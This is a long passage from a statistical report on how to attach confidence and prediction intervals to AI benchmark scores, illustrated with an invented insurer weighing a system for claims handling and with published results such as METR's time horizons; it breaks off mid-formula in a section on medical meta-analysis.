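# Reporting Uncertainty When Benchmark Scores Are Used to Predict How an AI System Will Perform in Use

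## What a benchmark score is asked to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run AI systems on benchmarks and publish the share of right answers as a score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, for example, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose automatic judge accepted or rejected each program. Most readers of such a score want to know how a system will do on their own work rather than on those 99 problems. Predicting that from the score requires further assumptions, each with its own uncertainty.

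In this report, a system is an AI model together with the prompts, tools and settings used with it. Changing any of these makes a different system, which may score differently. A case is one piece of work that the system does and someone marks, such as summarising one contract. Some researchers call this an "item" or "instance". A case in a benchmark is called a question. A task is a kind of work made up of many cases, such as summarising contracts, and the target task is the one somebody wants the system to do.

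In an invented example, an insurer is considering using System A to handle household claims. System A scored 85% on a public benchmark, answering 850 of 1,000 questions about business documents correctly. The insurer would run it with the same prompts, tools and settings as the testers used. Each case in the target task is one claim. System A reads the file and recommends whether to pay, and an experienced claims handler marks the recommendation right or wrong. The insurer might take the 85% to describe any of five quantities.

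| Quantity | For the insurer | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a rerun | System A's score if the testers put the same 1,000 questions to it again | Chance in the system's answers, in the old run and the new one |
| Benchmark accuracy | Its expected share of right answers on those 1,000 questions | Chance in the answers of the published run |
| Generalized accuracy | Its expected share of right answers on the wider population of questions from which the 1,000 come | The same, plus the choice of questions |
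| Average accuracy on the target task | Its expected share of right recommendations on the insurer's claims | The same, plus the differences between claims and benchmark questions |
| Outcome of one new case | Whether its recommendation on the next claim is right | The same, plus the differences between one claim and another and chance in the one new answer |

The terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares a benchmark to a test for people, in that the score is a measurement and anyone who infers something from it has to state the assumptions that connect the score to the inference. An assumption that supports the inference in one row of the table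 may not support the inference in another.

### Intervals for an average and for the next observation

Statisticians use one kind of interval for an average and another for a single new observation. Height data illustrate the difference. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average height of 175.1 cm for a sample of 2,690 American men aged 20 and over, with a standard error of 0.3 cm. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average of the population. These two numbers give a 90% confidence interval for the average height of American men of about 174.6 to 175.6 cm, which is one centimetre wide.

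Suppose someone has to guess the height of the next man they meet. The confidence interval is too narrow for this, since most men are shorter than 174.6 cm or taller than 175.6 cm. A more useful range is 162.2 to 187.2 cm, which covers the middle 90% of the men in the survey. This range is close to a 90% prediction interval and is 25 times as wide as the confidence interval.

A confidence interval is a range calculated to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as an average, at a stated rate over repeated sampling. A prediction interval is calculated to contain a new observation at a stated rate. The rate an interval achieves is its coverage. If a hundred survey teams each measured the heights of a sample of men and calculated a 90% confidence interval for the average height, about 90 of the intervals would contain the true average. If each team also calculated a 90% prediction interval and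 then measured one more man, about 90 of those intervals would contain his height. Coverage is a property of the method over many uses, and any particular interval either contains its target or misses it.

The two kinds of interval respond very differently to more data. Write σ for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual heights spread around their average, and *n* for the number of men in a simple random sample. For heights that follow a bell curve with a known σ, the 90% intervals extend on either side of the sample average by

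- confidence interval for the average: 1.645 × σ × √(1/*n*)
- prediction interval for the next man: 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/*n*)

A σ of 7.6 cm fits the percentiles in the survey, and gives these margins:

| Men measured | Margin for the average (cm) | Margin for the next man (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.95 | 13.11 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 12.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 12.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 12.50 |

The margin for the average shrinks towards nothing. The margin for the next man stops at 12.5 cm, because the 1 under the root stands for his own departure from the average, and measuring other men does nothing to reduce that. (The real survey's standard error is about twice what the simple formula gives for 2,690 men. Its staff sampled people in several stages and weighted the results, which costs precision.)

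Confusing the two intervals is common enough that a University of Texas guide to statistical errors has an entry on it, *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*. In its example, the 95% confidence interval for an average has a margin of about 0.5, while the 95% prediction interval for a single value, from the same data, has a margin of about 2. Reporting the narrower interval for a single value would understate the uncertainty by a factor of four.

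Some forecasts give probabilities instead of ranges. The corresponding measure of their quality is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, forecasts of an AI system's success are calibrated if the system succeeds in about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance. A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

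### From the rerun to the wider population of questions

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same system can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In the LeetCode experiment, each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Most of the variation in single results therefore came from some problems being harder than others. Zhou and colleagues attribute 74% of the variation to this for the median model, and the rest to chance in the answers. They measured this on one benchmark of short programs, with the setting that controls randomness fairly low, and the shares will differ in other set-ups.

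Suppose a quarter is also right for System A. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result at 85% is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. A quarter of that variance, spread over 1,000 questions, gives a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points, and so a 95% confidence interval of 85% plus or minus 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy. The score on a rerun is a new observation, so predicting it requires a prediction interval. Chance affects both the published run and the rerun, which multiplies the margin by √2, to about 1.6 points.

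Sometimes only the fixed questions matter. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner who knows the answers has what the test requires. The insurer, however, has no particular interest in these 1,000 questions. The benchmark's makers could have chosen another 1,000 that were just as good but happened to be somewhat easier or harder. This variation from the choice of questions adds to the variation from chance in the answers. With both included, the 95% interval is 85% plus or minus 2.2 points, and it now applies to generalized accuracy.

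An analyst who calculates an interval before deciding which quantity it is for can end up with one that is too narrow or too wide. To show this, Zhou and colleagues treated each model's 495 results, five on each of 99 problems, as independent and calculated the usual interval for a percentage. The interval was about half as wide as it should have been for accuracy on new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as it should have been for accuracy on the fixed 99 problems.

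### From the benchmark to the claims

The insurer's margin of 2.2 points applies to questions about business documents, and its claims don't come from that population. A claim file may contain photographs, a long correspondence and a policy with unusual exclusions. The insurer can't tell from the 850 right answers how much these differences matter. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the margin to 1.1 points, but the insurer would learn nothing more about how the system performs on claims.

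A benchmark score predicts performance on new questions well when they are of the same kind as the old ones. *GIM*, a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public part and a private part that no model could plausibly have seen in training. *GIM* (2026) reports ability estimates for 47 model configurations on each part, and the two sets of estimates have a correlation of about 0.97.

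System rankings agree much less closely between benchmarks that test different work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out work in many steps. Across six dissimilar benchmarks, the correlation between the rankings on any two ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer could choose a system by its rank on somebody else's benchmark with some confidence if the correlation were 0.85, but at 0.32 the choice would be little better than a guess.

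Public scores can also predict the order of systems without predicting the level of their scores, and vice versa. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares the entrants' public scores in one competition with their scores in a later, hidden phase. In the planning track, the order held up moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the average score fell by 11.3 points. In the execution track, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the public scores had no detectable relation to the hidden ones (a rank correlation of −0.13). The organisers' retrospective concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 teams whose public scores took only five distinct values. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* puts the 95% interval for this correlation at −0.64 to +0.45, so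 a moderate positive relation is still possible. The planning result is better evidence, and it should concern a buyer, because a drop of that size would take System A from 85% to about 74%, a change about five times the 2.2-point margin.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The results often seem to overstate usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

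### The next claim

Suppose the insurer knew that System A's average accuracy on claims was exactly 85%. It still wouldn't know whether the next recommendation would be right. With a 15% chance of error, a 95% prediction interval for a single claim has to include both outcomes, which makes it useless as a guide. Results for a batch of claims are easier to predict. Of the next 100 claims, System A would probably get between 78 and 92 right, and that spread comes entirely from which claims arrive and how the system happens to answer them.

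For a single claim, the useful prediction is a probability that depends on the claim, which an average score does not supply. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nobody can estimate from that score the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even knowing that the problem is very easy or very hard, and the score is a poor predictor of performance on other mathematics benchmarks. The insurer has the same problem if it attaches "85%" to every file. If the average is right, the forecast is calibrated, but a burst pipe with a plumber's invoice and a fire of disputed cause get the same number, so the staff cannot use it to decide which file to check.

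The public score is therefore precise, but it predicts performance on claims only weakly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises buyers of programming systems to find out, before using a public score, whether the questions are older than the model's training data, how reliably the marking rejects wrong answers, and who ran the test, with what set-up and on what mix of work. It then advises them to run the same procedure on their own work. The insurer could do this by giving System A 200 old claims for which its staff already know the right decision. If the result were near 85%, the 95% margin would be about 5 points, more than twice the margin of the public score, but it would apply to accuracy on claims.

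## Uncertainty about average accuracy on questions like those tested

The insurer's margin of about 5 points for its 200 old claims comes from a formula testers use for most published accuracies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply it to language models, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The formula then gives the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

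### The standard error of an accuracy

A right answer gets a mark of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If *p* is generalized accuracy, the mark on a randomly drawn question is 1 with probability *p*, so its average is *p*. The squared distance from that average is (1 − *p*)² for a right answer and *p*² for a wrong one. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the variance of a single mark, *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

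The variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers to *n* independent questions has variance *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number right by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The tester doesn't know *p*, so they use the observed score instead. For 1,600 questions and a score of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/1,600), or 1.08 percentage points. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 75% plus or minus 2.1 points. With 400 questions, the margin would be 4.2 points.

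Buyers often want to compare two systems. Suppose both score about 75% on the same 1,600 questions. If their marks were unrelated, the difference between the scores would have a margin of 3.0 points. In practice, both systems tend to fail on the same hard questions. Subtracting one system's marks from the other's, question by question, cancels out this shared difficulty. If the marks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the difference falls to 2.1 points. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two systems have answered the same questions.

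### Questions that share a source

The derivation assumed that questions are independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The 2,500 questions in the MGSM benchmark are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the tester multiplies the two marks' distances from the average score. The sum of these products, divided by *n*², goes on top of the ordinary squared standard error. If related questions tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions from results of Anthropic models:

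| Benchmark | What related questions share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | A problem, put in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP the error tripled, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H the correction hardly mattered.

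A simpler formula helps with planning. If every cluster has *m* questions, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters rather than within them. Suppose the 1,600 questions came from 160 documents, with ten questions on each:

| ρ | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent number of independent questions |
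|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.037 | 2.4 | 1,200 |
| 0.74 | 5.9 | 209 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 160 |

The two middle values come from real benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a ρ of 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming problems come from 12 software projects. The value of 0.74 is for GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics template.

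Qiu then measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of test questions from fewer sources. A small mathematics model attempted sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

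Methods that estimate the clustering from the test itself also work poorly when there are few clusters. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench, resampling whole projects gave 53% coverage with two projects and 0% with one, since a single project gives no evidence of how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other results, such as earlier systems' scores on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests, but coverage was as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

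The insurer should therefore check where its 200 old claims come from. If most of them followed a single storm, they would resemble each other, and a margin of 5 points would be too small.

### Repeated runs

Running the benchmark again reduces only the variance within questions, *W*, which comes from chance in the system's answers. The variance between questions, *B*, arises because the system is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others. With *K* runs of each of the *n* questions, the squared standard error for generalized accuracy is (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so *B* drops out and the squared standard error is *W*/(*Kn*).

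In the LeetCode experiment, about a quarter of the variance for the median model was chance in the answers. The same split for 1,600 independent questions and a score of 75% gives these 95% margins:

| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy (points) | Margin for generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.84 |

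After four runs of each question, the tester would do better to spend the money on new questions than on more runs. Repeated runs help more when the system's answers are less consistent. In Miller's example, the system's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two thirds of the variance then comes from chance in the answers, and running each question four times halves the total variance. The tester must average the runs of each question before calculating the standard error, because four answers to one question do not count as four independent questions.

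Some testers want to predict the score on a rerun. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, calculate a prediction interval for it directly from the scores of earlier runs. If *n* runs have an average score *x̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the interval for the average of *n′* new runs is

*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*n′*)

where *t* is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for having estimated *s* from only a few runs. After ten runs, the 95% margin is about 1.0 × *s* for the average of ten more runs and 2.4 × *s* for a single one. Blackwell and colleagues set *n′* equal to *n*, so their interval keeps shrinking as runs accumulate. A tester who plans only one rerun has to set *n′* to 1, and the margin then stays above 1.96 × *s* however many runs came before.

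They tried the method on six models, using two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 and one of 5,760. On the large set, every model but one reached an interval less than one percentage point wide within four runs. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo through both Microsoft's service and OpenAI's. Over 90 runs on the small set, it averaged 83.3% on one and 84.0% on the other, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. A buyer who uses a different host from the tester may therefore be using a slightly different system.

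Miller disagrees with Blackwell and colleagues about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Blackwell and colleagues recommend setting it to zero unless the tester wants creative answers or needs to test the default settings. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce variance. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies across questions, spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the rest wrong. The variance of a single mark stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, which asking each question repeatedly cannot reduce.

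Zero temperature makes a rerun on the same questions more predictable, which is what Blackwell and colleagues wanted. It doesn't necessarily do the same for generalized accuracy, and it changes the system. With zero temperature and a fixed random seed, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their large set rose from 55% to 59%, so the insurer should test at the setting it will use.

### Splitting the variance with a mixed model

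Suppose a system scores 75% on two benchmarks. On the first, it always answers three quarters of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. On the second, it has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. Rerunning the first benchmark would not make the score more precise, but rerunning the second would improve precision as much as testing the system on as many new questions.

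Keller and colleagues separate these kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model for one system is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *d*

where *P* is the chance of a right answer to a particular question, *a* is the system's general ability and *d* is how easy that question is. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, can take any value, while *P* stays between 0 and 1. The analyst assumes that the values of *d* come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its spread from the data. A large spread means that most of the variance is between questions. Averaging *P* over the benchmark's own questions gives benchmark accuracy, and averaging it over the whole bell curve gives generalized accuracy.

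Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report* summarises their findings. On GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy and about right for generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, with similar central estimates. The interval for generalized accuracy also includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, so two language models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on the wider population of questions is weak.

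Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard closely resemble the two invented benchmarks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" has logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. The models answered each question more consistently on Penguins in a Table than on Formal Fallacies, but their success varied more between questions. Rerunning questions would therefore help a tester more on Formal Fallacies, while adding new questions would help more on Penguins in a Table.

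The statistical model also estimates the difficulty of each question. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. The insurer's staff might likewise misjudge which claims will be hard for System A.

*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on statistical methods for these tests, strongly favours generalized linear models and calls Miller's paper "very myopic", though not wrong. That is harsh, since Miller's formulas can be checked by hand and need fewer assumptions. The mixed model's extra precision depends on how it describes the questions. For example, if a benchmark contains a cluster of questions with wrong answer keys, a single bell curve describes the questions badly and the interval may be too narrow. NIST acknowledges the additional assumptions and notes that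 the model provides some ways to check them.

### Small benchmarks

The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero for a system that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, as if its accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. With 19 right, the upper end of the 95% interval is 105%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to Miller's use of the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title) for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for systems whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

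They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. It calculates the standard error from each candidate *p*, whereas the ordinary method uses the observed score.

| Right answers | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
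| 75 of 100 | 66.5% to 83.5% | 65.7% to 82.5% |
| 1,200 of 1,600 | 72.9% to 77.1% | 72.8% to 77.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The tester starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval is 84% to 99.9%.

The dispute has little effect on a benchmark with 1,600 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the ordinary method for thousands of questions. At 100 questions and a score of 75%, the two intervals differ by a percentage point or less at each end. The shortfall in their simulation is an average that includes accuracies near 0% and 100%, where the ordinary formula does worst. But strong systems often score near 100%, and common statistical software calculates a Wilson interval with one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else for independent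 right-or-wrong marks.

For small benchmarks with related questions, neither Wilson's method nor the clustered standard error is enough. In another simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

Small benchmarks are common where questions are expensive to write or mark. MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, includes competitions with 6 to 12 proof problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes these as big enough to follow the field's progress but too small to compare models reliably. A model that solved all 30 problems in MathArena's version of AIME 2026 would have a Wilson interval from 89% to 100%.

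The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, has methods for even less data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends hierarchical Bayesian models even when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The models group questions by subject and subjects by wider field, and estimate all the levels together, so the estimate for a subject with few questions also uses results from other subjects.

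Suppose a system gets 5 of 10 questions right in one subject, while its true accuracy in other subjects averages 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten questions are weak evidence that its accuracy in this subject is unusually low, and a simple calculation that combines the score with the results from other subjects gives an estimate of about 66%. Moving the estimate toward the average usually reduces error, but it can hide a real weakness if the subject differs from the others in a way the earlier results did not show.

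A Bayesian model also gives the probability that accuracy exceeds a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that applies when a system correctly answers more than 25% of the questions on some dangerous subject, and ask how to treat scores of 24.9% and 25.1%. If a system got 6 of 20 questions right, its score of 30% would be above the threshold. But if we assume beforehand that all accuracies are equally likely, the probability that its true accuracy is above 25% is only 74%. The people who set the rule would have to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on.

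### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is harder to put an interval around than an accuracy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of work, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it from software problems that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It calls each problem a "task", though each is a single case with its own mark.

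In March 2026 METR explained the calculation. A system typically attempts each of about 230 problems eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and β determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, METR estimates *h* at 11 hours 59 minutes and the length with an 80% chance of success at about 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6. With a slope this shallow, if the curve were 5 percentage points too low around its midpoint, correcting it would raise the time horizon by about 40%.

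The problems fall into about 80 families of similar problems, and METR accounts for this with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws problems within those families, and attempts at those problems, in the same way. METR refits the curve to many data sets made this way and takes the 95% interval from the resulting time horizons. The interval therefore reflects which families and problems happened to be in the suite, as well as chance in the attempts.

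In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite and published new estimates, including these for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Suite | Problems | Problems of 8 hours or more | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 170 | 14 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| New | 228 | 31 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Adding more long problems narrowed the interval considerably, but its upper end was still more than twice the estimate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why the interval can be wide even with 228 problems. Its width depends mostly on problems near the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and the benchmark has few of those for a strong system. Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced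 the estimate to about 12 hours.

The interval does not include uncertainty about the method of analysis. METR tried several reasonable alternatives in March:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private problems only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 h 11 min) |
| No problem counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
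| Allowance for errors in the problems' lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

The problem lengths are uncertain because people's times vary and METR had to estimate many of them. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest problems. All four changes lower the estimate, so the published figure for Opus 4.6 was near the high end of what a reasonable analyst might have reported. METR found that such changes generally left the estimate within its intervals, and it regards the choice of problems as the largest source of uncertainty.

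The shape of the curve can also cause the estimated 50% time horizon to fall when results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short problems. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was shallower and reached 50% at a longer time. When METR replaced the results on all problems shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

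Changing the set of problems can also change the estimates. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 fell by 57%. This made progress since 2023 look faster, with the doubling time of the longest time horizons falling from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new problems probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

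Changing from software problems to other work could move the estimates much further. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks that a machine can grade. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that systems complete much shorter tasks in practice. Whatever the size of that gap, METR's intervals could not account for it, because the bootstrap resamples only the software problems already in the suite.

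## The interval for a task the system has not been tested on

A company may want to use a system for work that no tester has tried it on, so it needs a range for one more task. Statisticians can calculate one by treating the tasks in a test as a random draw from a population of tasks. In another invented example, a tester gives System A eight office tasks with 200 questions each:

| Task | Score (%) |
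|---|---|
| Sorting emails by subject | 92 |
| Finding dates in contracts | 88 |
| Extracting totals from invoices | 85 |
| Classifying expenses | 81 |
| Answering questions about company policy | 76 |
| Checking contracts for missing clauses | 70 |
| Matching payments to invoices | 62 |
| Reading scanned forms | 46 |

System A gets 1,200 of the 1,600 questions right, or 75%. If the tester pools all the questions and applies the ordinary formula, the 95% interval is about 73% to 77%. That is a reasonable range for accuracy on new questions from the same eight tasks in the same proportions. It would be a poor prediction of accuracy on a ninth task, since only one of the eight task scores lies inside it.

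### The average task and the new task

Write *x̄* for the average of the task scores, *k* for the number of tasks and *s* for the standard deviation of the scores. The 95% intervals are

- for the average task: *x̄* ± *t* × *s*/√*k*
- for a new task: *x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here "the average task" means average accuracy over the whole population of tasks, which matters to a firm that will use the system for many of them. As in the formula for heights, the 1 under the root accounts for the new task's difference from the population average. The multiplier *t* again comes from Student's t-distribution, this time with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom.

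For System A, the squared distances of the scores from 75 add up to 1,630. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives an *s* of 15.3 points, and *t* is 2.36.

| What the interval is for | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same eight tasks | 73 to 77 |
| The average task | 62 to 88 |
| A new task | 37 to 113 |

The formula can give an impossible score such as 113% because it assumes that task scores follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit. The usual remedy is to calculate on the logit scale, as in the mixed model. A score *p* becomes log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 92% becomes 2.44 and 46% becomes −0.16. Scores near 100% are spread out on this scale, and any value on it converts back to a percentage between 0 and 100.

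The eight logits have an average of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.84. The formula for a new task then gives −0.87 to 3.36, which converts back to about 29% to 97%. The interval for the average task hardly changes, at 63% to 88%, though its centre is now 78%. (A score of exactly 100% has an infinite logit. A tester with such scores can fit a mixed model to the individual marks instead.)

An interval from 29% to 97% excludes very little. A buyer who accepts a higher risk of being wrong can use an 80% interval, which runs from 49% to 92%.

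### More questions or more tasks

NIST's mixed model separates variation within questions from variation between them, and a tester can similarly separate variation within tasks from variation between them. The variance of the eight scores is 233 squared points. With 200 questions per task, the choice of questions and chance in the answers account for only about 8 of these. The other 225 or so come from real differences between the tasks. More questions would measure these differences more precisely but not reduce them.

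If the differences between tasks stay the same, other test designs would give roughly these 95% margins:

| Tasks | Questions per task | Margin for the average task (points) | Margin for a new task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 12.8 | 38.3 |
| 8 | 800 | 12.6 | 37.8 |
| 32 | 50 | 5.8 | 33.3 |
| 32 | 200 | 5.5 | 31.6 |
| Very many | 200 | close to 0 | 29.9 |

Quadrupling the questions on the same eight tasks barely narrows the margins. Spreading the original 1,600 questions over 32 tasks more than halves the margin for the average task. It also narrows the margin for a new task, mostly because the tester can estimate the spread between tasks better and use a smaller *t*. But the margin for a new task never falls much below 30 points, because tasks differ by that much.

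In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when ranking AI models, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks for agents. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that would persist under new conditions, such as new questions or a new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools). Single benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Adding similar questions, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10.

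Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of questions over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across varied kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to the level of a single system's score, because a model's particular advantage on one benchmark averages out only over more benchmarks.

More questions do help when tasks differ little. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines a 200-question sample from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the estimated score, and differences between categories for only 7.7%. The software projects in SWE-bench Verified are also fairly similar. Qiu calculates that 40 problems from two of its projects are worth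 about 26 problems chosen at random, a loss of only a third. A tester therefore has to estimate the spread between tasks before deciding how to spend the budget.

### Prediction intervals in medicine

Medical statisticians met this problem in meta-analysis, which combines trials of the same treatment. Each trial corresponds to a task, and each patient to a question. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the treatment has one true effect everywhere, much as pooling the 1,600 questions ignores differences between tasks. A random-effects analysis assumes that each trial has its own true effect, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation τ.

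Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, looked at 31 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes summaries of medical evidence. None of the reviews had used a random-effects model, but in 26 of them the trials differed enough to suggest moderate or large variation in the true effect.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, trace the usual prediction interval to a 2009 paper by Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter. It is

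average effect ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

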